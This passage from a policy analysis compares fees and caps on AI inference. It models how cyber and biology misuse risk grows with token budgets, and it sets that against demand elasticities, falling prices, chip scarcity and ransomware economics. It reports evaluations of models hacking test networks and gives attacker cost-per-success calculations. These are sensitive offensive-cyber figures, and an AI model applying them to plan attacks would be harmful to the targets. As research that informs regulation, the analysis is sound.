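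On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a harder range, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Of its successors, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The median run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which also cost about 60% less.

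A cap based on one generation of models can be far too loose for the next. For example, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task would have blocked most long attacks by Sonnet 4.5 but few by Mythos Preview. A fixed fee has a similar weakness, because a better model can increase both demand and harm.

### Thinner evidence on biology

For biology, recent work mostly reports scores at a single setting and doesn't show how they change with the inference budget. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model a score of about 61% on a test of practical virology, where human experts average 21.6%. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks from AI, found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in ability.

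More reasoning did not steadily improve accuracy on the biology and chemistry questions in *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), and short to medium-length runs were most accurate. This is weak evidence against a benefit from larger budgets, because models may reason longer on harder questions.

Repeated attempts may matter more for computational work. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to rebuild published biological AI tools within 12 hours. In three attempts at the most complex tool, Claude Opus 5, working from the full paper, reached 7.4%, 60.0% and 1.1% of the original's score. Someone who kept the best attempt would do far better than the 23% average. Even that attempt was flawed, because nearly all its protein designs lacked a structure common in the original tool's output.

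The risk from biological knowledge may therefore depend less on the token budget than the risk from hacking does. There is too little evidence to estimate how much risk rises as the budget grows.

### From success rates to marginal harm

AISI's March post gives an illustration that can be turned into a marginal harm curve: a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, which is 4.64 doublings, so each doubling adds 25 ÷ 4.64 = 5.4 points. If the gain per doubling is constant, the success rate in percent at a budget of T million tokens is

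5 + 7.77 × ln(T/2)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of this curve is 7.77/T. One more million tokens therefore adds about 3.9 points at a budget of 2 million but only 0.16 points at 50 million.

Suppose each success causes $1,000 of damage to other people on average, counting the successes of the many users who attack nobody. Marginal harm is then about $39 per million tokens at a budget of 2 million tokens and $1.55 at 50 million. This falls as the budget grows, so d is negative.

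This assumes that every success does the same damage, but the tasks that only a large budget can complete are longer and may be more harmful. In AISI's July analysis, models given 20 times the tokens could complete tasks 7 times as long. Suppose that task length follows a power law in tokens, and that damage is proportional to the length of the longest task a model can reliably complete. Marginal harm at the higher budget is then 7/20, or about a third, of its level at the lower one, a much smaller fall than in the $1,000 example. If damage instead grows with the square of the length, marginal harm rises to 49/20, or about 2.5 times, its level at the lower budget. A regulator would therefore need to know which attacks a larger budget makes possible, as well as how many.

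### When marginal harm falls

If marginal harm falls slowly as use grows, a fee has a larger advantage over a cap than it does when harm is flat. In the market from the earlier examples, b is 1 and demand shifts by $10 either way. The fee's advantage Δ is $50 with flat harm, and 100 × (1 + 0.5)/2 = $75 when d is −0.5. When demand rises by $10, the best level of use rises by 20 units, because each extra unit is less harmful than the one before. A fee lets use rise by 10 of those units, while a cap keeps use where it was.

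The formula stops working if marginal harm falls faster than private value, so that b + d is below zero. Total private value minus total harm, with demand at its expected level, is

(a − h)Q − (b + d)Q²/2

Normally the squared term is subtracted, so net benefit peaks where the two marginal curves cross. If b + d is negative, the squared term is added and net benefit is lowest at the crossing point, so a regulator that aimed for that point would choose the worst level of use. The best level is then either zero or the level at which users would stop without any rule.

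The hacking curve can easily produce this situation. Suppose every million tokens, up to 50 million, is worth $10 to the user beyond its cost. The table shows the net benefit for one task under different limits if a successful hack does $1,000 or $2,000 of damage on average.

| Limit per task | Success rate | Private value | Net benefit, $1,000 damage | Net benefit, $2,000 damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
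| No use allowed | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 million tokens | 5% | $20 | −$30 | −$80 |
| 8 million tokens | 15.8% | $80 | −$78 | −$235 |
| 20 million tokens | 22.9% | $200 | −$29 | −$258 |
| 50 million tokens | 30% | $500 | $200 | −$100 |

If the damage is $1,000, the best policy is no limit. If it is $2,000, the best policy is a ban, or at most an allowance of about a million tokens, where the fitted success rate drops to zero. In both cases, a limit of 8 million or 20 million tokens is worse than either extreme. The 8 million limit removes 84% of the private value but leaves more than half of the risk. A fee isn't a good compromise either, because a fee below $10 per million tokens changes nothing and a fee above $10 stops all use.

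This result applies to a per-task budget limit and depends on private value falling more slowly than harm. If users also gain most from their first few million tokens, b is larger and a middle course may be best.

### When one task has a minimum budget

The conclusion changes if the main concern is a single attack that needs 30 million tokens. Marginal harm is then zero below 30 million tokens, jumps at that point, and returns to zero once the attack has succeeded. Across a range that includes the jump, harm behaves as if d were large and positive, so Δ is negative and a cap is better.

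Suppose that a successful attack does $1,000 of damage and that the next million tokens is worth 40 − T dollars to the user, where T is the number of millions already used. Demand again shifts by $10 either way. A cap just below 30 million tokens prevents the attack and leaves an average private value of about $750 per task. To prevent it with a fee, the regulator must charge slightly more than $20 per million tokens, which stops users just below 30 million when demand is high but at about 10 million when demand is low. Average private value is then about $650, so the cap is better by about $100. A lower fee would do worse still because it would allow the attack when demand is high.

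A cap protects against an attack only if it is below the minimum number of tokens the attack needs. A limit of 40 million tokens gives no protection against an attack that needs 30 million, and a new model may lower that minimum to 10 million.

### When total use grows through separate attempts

Total inference use can also grow because people run more tasks, with the same budget for each. If 2 million tokens give a 5% chance of breaking into one company, and a success does $1,000 of damage, each attempt adds $50 of expected harm. A thousand attempts against a thousand similar companies still add $50 each, so marginal harm stays at $25 per million tokens. In this case d is zero and Δ is s²/(2b), and only falling marginal harm would favour a fee more. Harm would rise more steeply if the attacks overwhelmed the people who repair systems, and it would level off if all the attempts had the same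 target.

For this reason, the same technology can need both a cap per task and a fee on total use. A cap per task might even increase harm if it leads attackers to spread their tokens over more targets. In AISI's illustration, one attempt with 50 million tokens succeeds 30% of the time, an average of 0.3 successes. Splitting those tokens evenly across 25 targets gives an average of 1.25 successes.

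That comparison assumes that short attempts have a real chance of success, which they do not when an attack has a high minimum budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a fixed budget into ten attempts raised success only from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench and from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Several newer models did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was divided. As in hacking, each step in these tasks builds on earlier ones, but the comparison did not include the hacking tests. Agents could also work in teams and share their findings. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) notes that there is little public evidence on how a team's success at hacking grows with the number of agents, and the results it examines, for 1, 4 and 16 agents, do not establish a general rule.

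### From test success to real damage

Real harm depends on more than a model's success rate. Someone must want to cause it, the provider's safeguards must fail, the attack must work against a defended target, and the victim must suffer a loss. Each of these conditions can change how the risk of harm grows with the inference budget.

A larger inference budget adds no risk of harm if safeguards make the model refuse to start. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models 39 hacking challenges, each three times. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. But DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, refused none, and its success rate rose from 76.1% to 86.4% when the spending limit per challenge increased from $0.80 to $2.10.

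The same study tested defence by having models investigate records of past attacks. Doubling DeepSeek's spending limit raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. This is too little evidence to conclude that larger budgets help attackers more than defenders, because it comes from one model and an old public test whose answers some models had partly memorized. Defenders also search their own software for weaknesses, which is closer to the hacking challenges, where the larger budget did help.

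AISI's first two ranges have no active defenders, and the attacker starts inside the network. Zero Energy is better protected, but AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that hacking tests should include active defenders.

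Defenders could change the shape of the curve as well as its height, because a longer attack gives them more time to notice it. Suppose that each million tokens of activity carries a 2% chance of detection, and that detection ends the attack. AISI's illustrative success rate of 5% at 2 million tokens then falls to 4.8%, and its 30% at 50 million tokens falls to 10.9%. The chance of success peaks at about 15% with a budget of 18 million tokens and declines with larger budgets. An attacker who did most of the reasoning offline would face less of this risk, since defenders can detect only activity on the network. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* cites a recent real example of a long attack, in which a swarm of autonomous agents kept up an intrusion for several days.

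In biology, the gap between a test result and real damage includes laboratory work. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far the usual tests are from estimating actual risk. A 2025 trial by Active Site found that AI help did not make novices more successful in a real laboratory. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill may not be the only reason for the result. Models from 2026 gave better advice, which makes the trial weaker evidence about current models than it first seemed, though a novice would still have to do the laboratory work.

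## What is lost when inference is restricted, and how well can that be known?

The harm curve has to be compared with the private value of inference. Private value should be easier to measure, because inference, unlike harm, has a market price. Economists have begun to estimate this value from sales records, but most of their estimates come from a single marketplace and cover less than a regulator would want to know.

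### Reading the loss from a demand curve

A demand curve shows how much inference people would buy at each price. Its height at a given quantity is what the next unit is worth to its buyer, and subtracting the cost of supplying that unit gives the marginal private value. In the market from the earlier examples, this value is 100 − Q dollars per unit of ten million tokens, so people would use 100 units without a cap. A cap of 64 units blocks the last 36. The marginal private value falls from $36 for the first blocked unit to almost nothing for the last, so the total loss is the area of a triangle, 36 × 36/2 = $648.

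A $36 fee blocks the same units and causes the same loss. Users also pay $2,304 in fees on the 64 units they still buy, but the government receives that money, so it is a transfer rather than a loss.

Economists usually report the steepness of demand as a price elasticity, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. The slope b in the fee-or-cap formula is p/(eQ), where p is the price, e the elasticity and Q the quantity. At the earlier supply cost of $10 per million tokens, a unit costs $100, so the invented market has an elasticity of 1 at 100 units.

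For small restrictions, a fee that raises the price by a fraction f causes a loss of about ef²/2 as a share of users' spending, where e is the price elasticity of demand. A cap that cuts use by a fraction x causes a loss of about x²/(2e). With an elasticity of 1.1, the loss is about 2.2% of spending for a 20% fee and 1.8% for a 20% cut in use. With an elasticity of 0.3, it is 0.6% for the fee and 6.7% for the cut. A regulator that overestimates the elasticity will therefore underestimate the loss from a cap.

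The loss from a large restriction is much harder to estimate, because nobody has seen what users would pay if inference were really scarce. Suppose a cap cuts use by 90% and demand has an elasticity of 1 at today's price. The loss is about 40% of current spending if the demand curve is a straight line, but about 140% if the elasticity stays at 1 all the way up the curve. Sales records at ordinary prices fit both curves equally well.

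The demand curve also omits some value. People on free plans and flat subscriptions don't pay per token, and some benefits go to people other than the buyer, such as customers of a company that fixes its software.

### An elasticity just above one

The main study of demand, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), uses records from Microsoft Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. Its elasticity estimates come from the OpenRouter records.

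Better models cost more and attract more users, so a simple comparison of prices and sales would be misleading about how price affects sales. Demirer and colleagues instead studied open-weight models, which many companies host at different prices. Because these hosts sell tokens from the same model, a difference in their sales is more likely to reflect price. The data cover 32,539 combinations of host, model and day.

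The estimated price elasticity was 0.55 without adjusting for differences between models and 1.08 when comparing hosts of the same model. The preferred estimate, which also adjusts for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, was 1.11. At that elasticity, a host that raised its price by 10% would lose about 11% of its tokens. The standard error of 0.22 gives a range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the true elasticity could be below 1.

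Two features of the market complicate the estimate. OpenRouter's software often chooses the host, partly by price, so some of the measured price sensitivity reflects the algorithm's choices rather than customers' choices. Hosts also have limited capacity and slow down when busy, which affects demand.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a later journal article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, compares inference with earlier general-purpose technologies and puts the fall in the price of a given level of intelligence at roughly a thousandfold. Passages quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, a post by the blogger asator, describe firms moving up to more capable models when prices fall instead of just buying the same ability for less. Another passage, quoted in asator's *KI ist anders*, describes the applications that turn models into usable products as still in their infancy in most industries.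 Today's demand curve therefore leaves out demand for applications that nobody has built yet.

### Other estimates and the 2026 discounts

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, used a different method on 27 weeks of OpenRouter data. Individual models' prices hardly moved, so Lisk grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products and followed the average price of each group. The estimated elasticity was 0.78 when Lisk assumed a total market twice the size of OpenRouter's observed use, and 1.10 when Lisk assumed one 1.5 times the size. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

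Other estimates are much lower. BestHub's *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs* cites OpenRouter's own research, in which a 10% price cut is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That estimate appears to come from comparing different models with one another, so it probably has the bias that Demirer and colleagues tried to remove.

Price cuts in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes a 50% discount, from 27 July to 14 August, on Terra and Luna, the mid-range and cheapest versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI also cut its own list prices on 30 July, so for most of the period Terra was 60% cheaper than before and Luna 90% cheaper. Daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and of Luna 13.8-fold, while use of the flagship, Sol, whose price did not change, rose 1.1-fold.

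These jumps imply elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna. But all three models had been on sale for less than three weeks when the discount began, so many customers had barely tried them during the baseline period.

New use was probably a large part of the increase in Terra and Luna's tokens, but the exact amount depends on how fast rivals would have grown without the discount. The two models went from 0.7% to 7.8% of OpenRouter's tokens, while rival companies' share fell by 5.3 points and that of other OpenAI models by 1.9. OpenRouter concluded from this that about three quarters of the gain came from competitors, but a share can fall without anyone switching. If two models go from 7 tokens to 84 while all others stay at 993, the pair's share rises from 0.7% to 7.8% and no rival loses a token. Most rivals' token counts in fact rose a little during the discount, though Anthropic's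 did not.

About 32% of the customers who used Terra or Luna during the discount used them again in the six days afterwards, when average daily use was 1.38 times higher. A minority of large accounts must therefore have driven the later volume. OpenAI's own price cuts were still in force, so this does not show what happens when prices return to their old level.

New models seem to take fewer customers from rivals than discounts do. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, citing work by Fradkin and co-authors, reports that demand for a new model rarely comes from other developers' customers. In Demirer and colleagues' data, use of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced use of its predecessor almost one for one, while Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to enlarge the market.

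*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) seems to find the opposite, that rivals' newer models take four fifths of the revenue share a model loses. But it measures shares of a market whose revenue grows about twelvefold in a typical leading model's first year. Such a model can lose 96% of its share and still earn almost as much as before.

### From one marketplace to all inference

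Customers can avoid one host's price rise by switching to another host, but they couldn't avoid a fee on all inference that way. If one of two identical hosts raises its price by 10%, it might lose 11% of its tokens, with 8 points moving to the other host and 3 points lost because customers abandon the work. If both hosts raise their prices by 10%, each loses only the 3%. In this example, the elasticity is 1.1 for one host but 0.3 for the market. Demirer and colleagues also expect the elasticity of total demand to be substantially smaller than their estimates.

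OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Zhang and colleagues call them the most price-sensitive segment. The data company YipitData found that they switched quickly to cheaper models in early 2026, while large enterprises stayed with the leading ones.

But short-run estimates understate how much usage responds to price, because companies need months or years to build products around cheap inference. OpenRouter's traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. With an elasticity of 1.1, prices would have had to fall more than 5,000-fold to produce that growth, so most of it came from new customers and new uses, which short-run estimates leave out.

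Whether the elasticity is 1.1 or 0.3 can determine whether a fee or a cap is better. Suppose that, at any given price, demand shocks move use by 10 units either way. The fee's advantage over a cap is then 100 × (b − d)/2. Take the invented market with a harm slope d of 1. If the elasticity is 1.1, b is 0.91 and a cap is better by about $5. If the elasticity is 0.3, b is 3.33 and a fee is better by about $117.

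The right elasticity depends on how much of the market the rule covers. The high figure is roughly right for a fee on one provider, though much of the lost use will move elsewhere. An intermediate figure suits a national fee, since some customers could buy from abroad.

### How fast prices are falling

Even a well-measured demand curve goes out of date quickly, because the cost of supply keeps falling. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost to run models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Using only models that no earlier model beat on both score and cost, they estimated that the cost of a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. The factor was 5.3 for difficult science questions, 11.7 for competition mathematics and 4.7 for software engineering. The software engineering estimate rests on only 13 data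 points, so the cost there may not have fallen at all.

Gundlach and colleagues split the fall in cost into three causes by using open-weight models, which sell at thin margins because any company can host them. On the science questions, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year among open-weight models. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of 1.4, which leaves 3.2 for better algorithms. Across all models, the cost fell faster by a further factor of about 1.2, probably because profit margins shrank. On mathematics, this last factor was about 2.5. Margins cannot shrink forever, so a forecast that continues the overall trend is likely to overstate future falls.

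Newer estimates of how fast AI prices are falling differ widely. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 posted prices and found that the price per token at a given level of ability fell by about 40% a year, with an interval of roughly 10% to 59%. Zhu's price index did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of completing a task has fallen thirteenfold a year since 2023.

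| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Completing a task to a fixed standard | Since 2023 | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | Inference at a given quality | 2024 to 2026 | 3.3 times (70%) |
| Zhu | A token at a given level of ability, across the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times (40%) |
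| Zhu | A token from the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 times (7%) |

The highest figures track the lowest price of reaching a fixed standard, while Zhu's cover all the models on sale, including many that a careful buyer would avoid. Most of the fall in price comes from new models, since existing ones rarely change price.

Counting tokens also misses savings from models that need fewer of them. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini took about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 took about 5 million in December. A fee of $1 per million output tokens would have added about $43 to the cost of that score in April and about $5 in December. Zhu, however, could not establish that the quality-adjusted price per completed task had fallen, though there was little data for that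 test.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the leading models were larger and reasoned for longer.

### Forecasting demand at a given fee

Sudden changes are harder to plan for than a steady trend. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, matched or beat GPT-5.5, the flagship from eleven weeks earlier, on much professional work at a fifth of the price per input token. Luna went on sale at $1 per million input tokens, and three weeks later OpenAI cut the price to 20 cents.

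OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* attributes the price cuts to efficiency gains, and the programmer Willison (2026) describes how the company used its flagship model, Sol, to find some of them. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also points to pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models. According to the investor Tunguz, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 the same week at $50 per million output tokens, double the price of Opus 5.

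A fall in the cost of supply raises marginal private value by the same amount, so it acts as a demand shock in the fee-or-cap formula. The regulator can allow for an expected fall, so only its forecast error counts towards the variance s². Suppose supply costs $10 per million tokens today and is equally likely to cost $6 in a year, based on Zhu's rate, or $1, based on the top of Gundlach and colleagues' range. The regulator plans for $3.50 and will be wrong by $2.50 either way, which is $25 per unit of ten million tokens.

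The earlier examples used shocks of $10, so s² was 100, but it is now 625. With the gentle harm curve, the fee's advantage rises from $37.50 to $234, and with the steep curve, its disadvantage grows from $150 to $938. Choosing the wrong instrument therefore costs about six times as much. Uncertain costs also weaken any fee or cap that the regulator seldom revises.

### When a better model is also a more dangerous one

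When tokens become cheaper to supply, people buy more of them, but each token is no more dangerous. A more capable model may increase both demand and the harm per token, because the skills needed for long hacking tasks, such as reading code and recovering from mistakes, also make a model valuable to a software company. This is the main reason to expect k, the covariance between demand and harm, to be positive, which favours a cap.

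The launch of GPT-5.6 fits this pattern, with more useful models and official concern arriving together. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Terra was competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price, and that the US government had asked it to start the release with a small group of trusted partners. The request does not prove that each token had become more dangerous.

The link between a model's general usefulness and its ability to do harm is not perfect. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability, while Epoch AI puts the average gap in general ability at four months. These measures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a new model can become useful for ordinary tasks before it becomes comparably able to do harm.

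Whether k is large enough to favour a cap depends on what causes demand shocks. Suppose each extra dollar of value from a better model brings 80 cents of extra harm, while changes in supply cost leave the harm per token unchanged. Suppose also that the two kinds of shock are independent, b is 1 and the harm curve is the gentle one. The table shows how the answer changes as the split between the two sources varies, with total variance fixed at 400.

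| Variance from supply cost | Variance from better models | k | Fee's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 80 | +$70 |
| 100 | 300 | 240 | −$90 |

A fee is therefore suited to periods when prices fall erratically but abilities change little, while a cap is suited to periods when abilities jump suddenly. None of the demand studies measures harm, so they give no estimate of k.

Better safeguards could instead make harm fall as demand rises. Claude Fable 5 refused every hacking challenge in Kassianik and colleagues' tests, while an older, weaker model without such safeguards would have attempted some of them. If a new model adds $10 to the value of a unit of inference compute and its safeguards remove $3 of expected harm, demand and harm move in opposite directions, which strengthens the case for a fee.

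This contrary case is plausible for models that stay on a provider's servers, as long as the safeguards hold, but weak for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. For a market-wide rule, it is safer to assume a positive k, though probably a smaller one than an estimate based on hacking scores alone.

### When all the chips are busy

Everything so far assumes that providers can supply as much inference as users will pay for, but in 2026 they often could not. Tunguz quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying that cloud chips had sold out, and Amazon's as saying that the demand already in place for 2028 was striking. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) adds that buyers cannot store or resell tokens, so nobody can save them in a quiet month for a busy one.

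Suppose the chips in the invented market can supply only 50 units. Users value the fiftieth unit at $50 above its cost, so the price rises until providers earn a $50 premium on each unit. If the government charges a fee of $36 per unit, providers cannot pass it on, because a higher price would leave chips idle. They pay the fee out of the premium and keep $14, and use stays at 50. A cap of 64 units also has no effect, because the chips cannot supply that many. If demand shifts by $10 in either direction, use is still 50 under both rules, and they differ only in that the fee moves $1,800 from providers to the government.

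Many providers keep their posted prices fixed and ration access through queues and usage limits. A fee has a similar result in these cases, because customers waiting in the queue replace those it drives away.

A fee above $50 would reduce use. If it were still too low, scarce chips would limit the damage by capping use, even without a regulatory cap. With a fee of $55, for example, users want 55 units when demand is high but can get only 50.

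A fee and a cap have different effects once capacity grows. If capacity doubles to 100 units, use under the $36 fee can follow demand again, and the formula applies again. Investors will keep building under a fee as long as users will pay the cost of supply plus the fee, but they have little reason to build beyond a cap they expect to last.

The change could come within a few years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and that a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. Token output can grow much sooner, because better software gets more tokens from the same chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open ones. Some models are not short of capacity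 even now. Luna, for example, had enough for its use on OpenRouter to rise almost fourteenfold within three weeks.

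## Would a fee deter the users who do harm?

Where chips are not scarce, a fee reduces how much inference people buy, but how far it reduces harm depends on who cuts back.

### One fee for very different users

The $5 of harm per million tokens in the earlier cyberattack example was an average. If one token in a thousand accounts for all the harm, the harmful tokens cause $5,000 of harm per million, a thousand times a uniform fee of $5 per million.

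The average harm is not even the best single fee unless all users react to price in the same way. Kang cites a 1973 result by the economist Diamond on this point. Let r be the amount of use that a group gives up when the fee rises by $1, and h the harm that the group does per unit. At a fee of t, the last unit each user buys is worth t to them beyond its cost. A slightly higher fee removes r such units from each group, and each one removed loses t of private value and prevents h of harm. With two groups the gain is r₁(h₁ − t) + r₂(h₂ − t), which falls to zero when

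t = (r₁h₁ + r₂h₂)/(r₁ + r₂)

If both groups cut their use by the same percentage, the best fee in the example is $5. If the harmful users react only a tenth as strongly, the best fee falls to about 50 cents. If they do not react at all, the best fee is zero, because any fee would only discourage harmless work.

### Adding $10,000 to the cost of an attack

How strongly attackers would react to a fee depends on what they already pay for inference and what they expect to gain from it. In its March hacking tests, AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and always less than $60. If every run had used all its tokens, the average price would have been about $0.20 per million. Some runs ended early, so the true price was somewhat higher.

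To add $10,000 to the cost of such a run, which uses 50 million tokens, a government would have to charge $10,000/50 = $200 per million tokens, a thousand times the price of the tokens themselves.

The ratio of the fee to the price depends on the model. A run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost AISI roughly $85, or $0.85 per million, so a fee of $200 per million tokens would be about 235 times the price. The same run with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost an estimated $1.19, so the fee would be about 17,000 times the price.

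List prices are much higher. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* gives $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos Preview. But most of the tokens in a long run are earlier text that the model rereads at each step, and providers usually bill repeated text at a steep discount. Crosley quotes and corrects an estimate of $12,500 for one 100-million-token Mythos run, which was calculated using the output price for every token.

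Everyone else would pay the fee too. A programmer whose agent uses 5 million tokens to repair software would pay $1,000 on top of about $1 for the inference. Defenders would also pay heavily. AISI describes how a frontier model found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user of a system reach other users' data, a weakness that routine review would probably have missed. The search cost under £150 in tokens. At Opus prices, that buys roughly 200 million tokens, on which the fee would be about $40,000.

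Nobody knows how much ordinary use would continue. The largest price change in the demand evidence is the tenfold cut in the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, while this fee would raise the price a thousandfold. If the elasticity stayed at 1.1 throughout that rise, 99.95% of use would disappear, and at 0.3, about 87% would. If demand instead followed a straight line, with an elasticity of 1.1 at the current price, it would reach zero before the price doubled.

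### What an attacker stands to gain

Ransomware groups break into companies, steal or lock their data and demand payment. Coveware helps victims respond to these attacks, and its *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) gives figures for the incidents it handled in the third quarter of 2026. Nearly 80% ended without payment. Victims who paid gave the attackers $1,025,278 on average, with a median of $400,000, so the average across all incidents was about $205,000.

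In AISI's illustration, a model given 50 million tokens succeeds 30% of the time. If real attacks succeeded at that rate, each run would bring in about $61,500 on average, and the $10,000 fee would be about a sixth of that. The attack would stay profitable as long as at least one run in 20 succeeded.

States have even more to gain. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the country's cryptocurrency thefts in 2026 alone at $7.4 billion, enough to pay for 740,000 runs at $10,010 each. Euronews' *North Korean hackers suspected in €332.8m crypto heist* (2026) reports a single suspected theft of €332.8 million, which would pay for more than 30,000 runs. These sums show what the thieves could afford, not that they used AI. A state that spies or sabotages may not need the attack to make money.

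Less successful criminals earn far less. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis put the median ransom at $12,738 in 2024 and $59,556 in 2025. Coveware's figures are higher partly because they cover only victims it assisted.

The fee that makes an attack unprofitable also depends on how the attacker divides tokens among attempts. AISI's partner Irregular proposed measuring the "cost per success", which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI found that on difficult challenges this cost falls and then rises as the budget per attempt grows. On the curve fitted earlier to AISI's illustration, the budget with the lowest cost per success is about 2.9 million tokens. Attempts of that size succeed 7.8% of the time, so each success takes 37 million tokens on average, compared with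 167 million for attempts of 50 million tokens. An attacker with plenty of targets can therefore respond to a fee by making shorter attempts.

The table shows the fee per million tokens at which an attack stops paying, assuming that one victim in five pays.

| Ransom | Average gain per break-in | Fee that stops attacks needing 50 million tokens | Fee that also stops short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
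| $12,738 (median, 2024) | $2,500 | $15 | $70 |
| $59,556 (median, 2025) | $11,900 | $71 | $320 |
| $400,000 (Coveware's median) | $80,000 | $480 | $2,200 |
| $1,025,278 (Coveware's average) | $205,000 | $1,230 | $5,600 |

A $200 fee would stop the least profitable attacks and moderately profitable ones that need a long run, but not an attacker who expects a ransom of the size Coveware's clients typically pay.

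These estimates are based on inference being the attacker's main cost, which it often isn't. Coveware warns that several groups now target senior lawyers with tailored emails and phone calls instead of breaking through technical defences. A fee on tokens would make little difference to callers who persuade a lawyer into giving them access.

### Whom a fee can still deter

A fee can be useful without stopping the richest attackers. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical study of attackers and defenders, treats an attack as profitable only when b(1 − p) > c, where b is the gain from a successful attack, c is the cost of launching it and p is the probability that it fails. Attacks stop being profitable once p reaches 1 − c/b, and this threshold falls as c rises.

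If an attack costs the attacker $10 and a successful one gains $205,000, defenders must block 99.995% of attacks to make them unprofitable. Adding $10,000 to the cost lowers this to about 95%, which is still demanding. If the gain is $11,900, the same increase lowers the required rate from 99.9% to 16%. A fee can make ordinary defences good enough against attackers who have little to gain.

Attackers would also have to pay the fee before they collect any ransom. If 30% of runs succeed and a fifth of victims pay, a group needs about 17 runs on average for each ransom it collects. Those runs would cost around $167,000 with the fee and $167 without it. An established gang could finance this from earlier crimes, but a beginner probably could not.

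The case for a fee is even stronger for misuse that earns very little per token. Suppose a fraudster uses 10,000 tokens to write to each target and earns an average of one cent per target. A million tokens then bring in $1. If the price is $0.20 per million tokens, a fee just above $0.80 per million stops the fraud. Honest users would then pay about five times the old price, which is far less than a thousand times.

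### When the regulator cannot tell who does the harm

If the regulator could identify harmful tokens, it could charge for those alone. Kang's 2026 paper examines what the regulator should do when it knows only the average harm.

In Kang's model, many users buy one good, and each unit costs the same to supply. Users differ in how much they want the good and in how much harm they do to others per unit. The regulator knows from purchases how demand varies between users, and it knows the average harm per unit across users, μ. It may not know the selection, which is how harm per unit varies with demand. Selection is positive if users with stronger demand do more harm per unit and negative if they do less.

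The regulator can choose any schedule that links a user's payment to the amount used, such as a flat fee, a fee that rises with use, a discount, or a cap, which is an infinite price above some amount. It cannot sort users by asking how harmful they are, because everyone would give the answer that brought better terms. Because everyone chooses freely from the same schedule, users with stronger demand always use at least as much as those with weaker demand.

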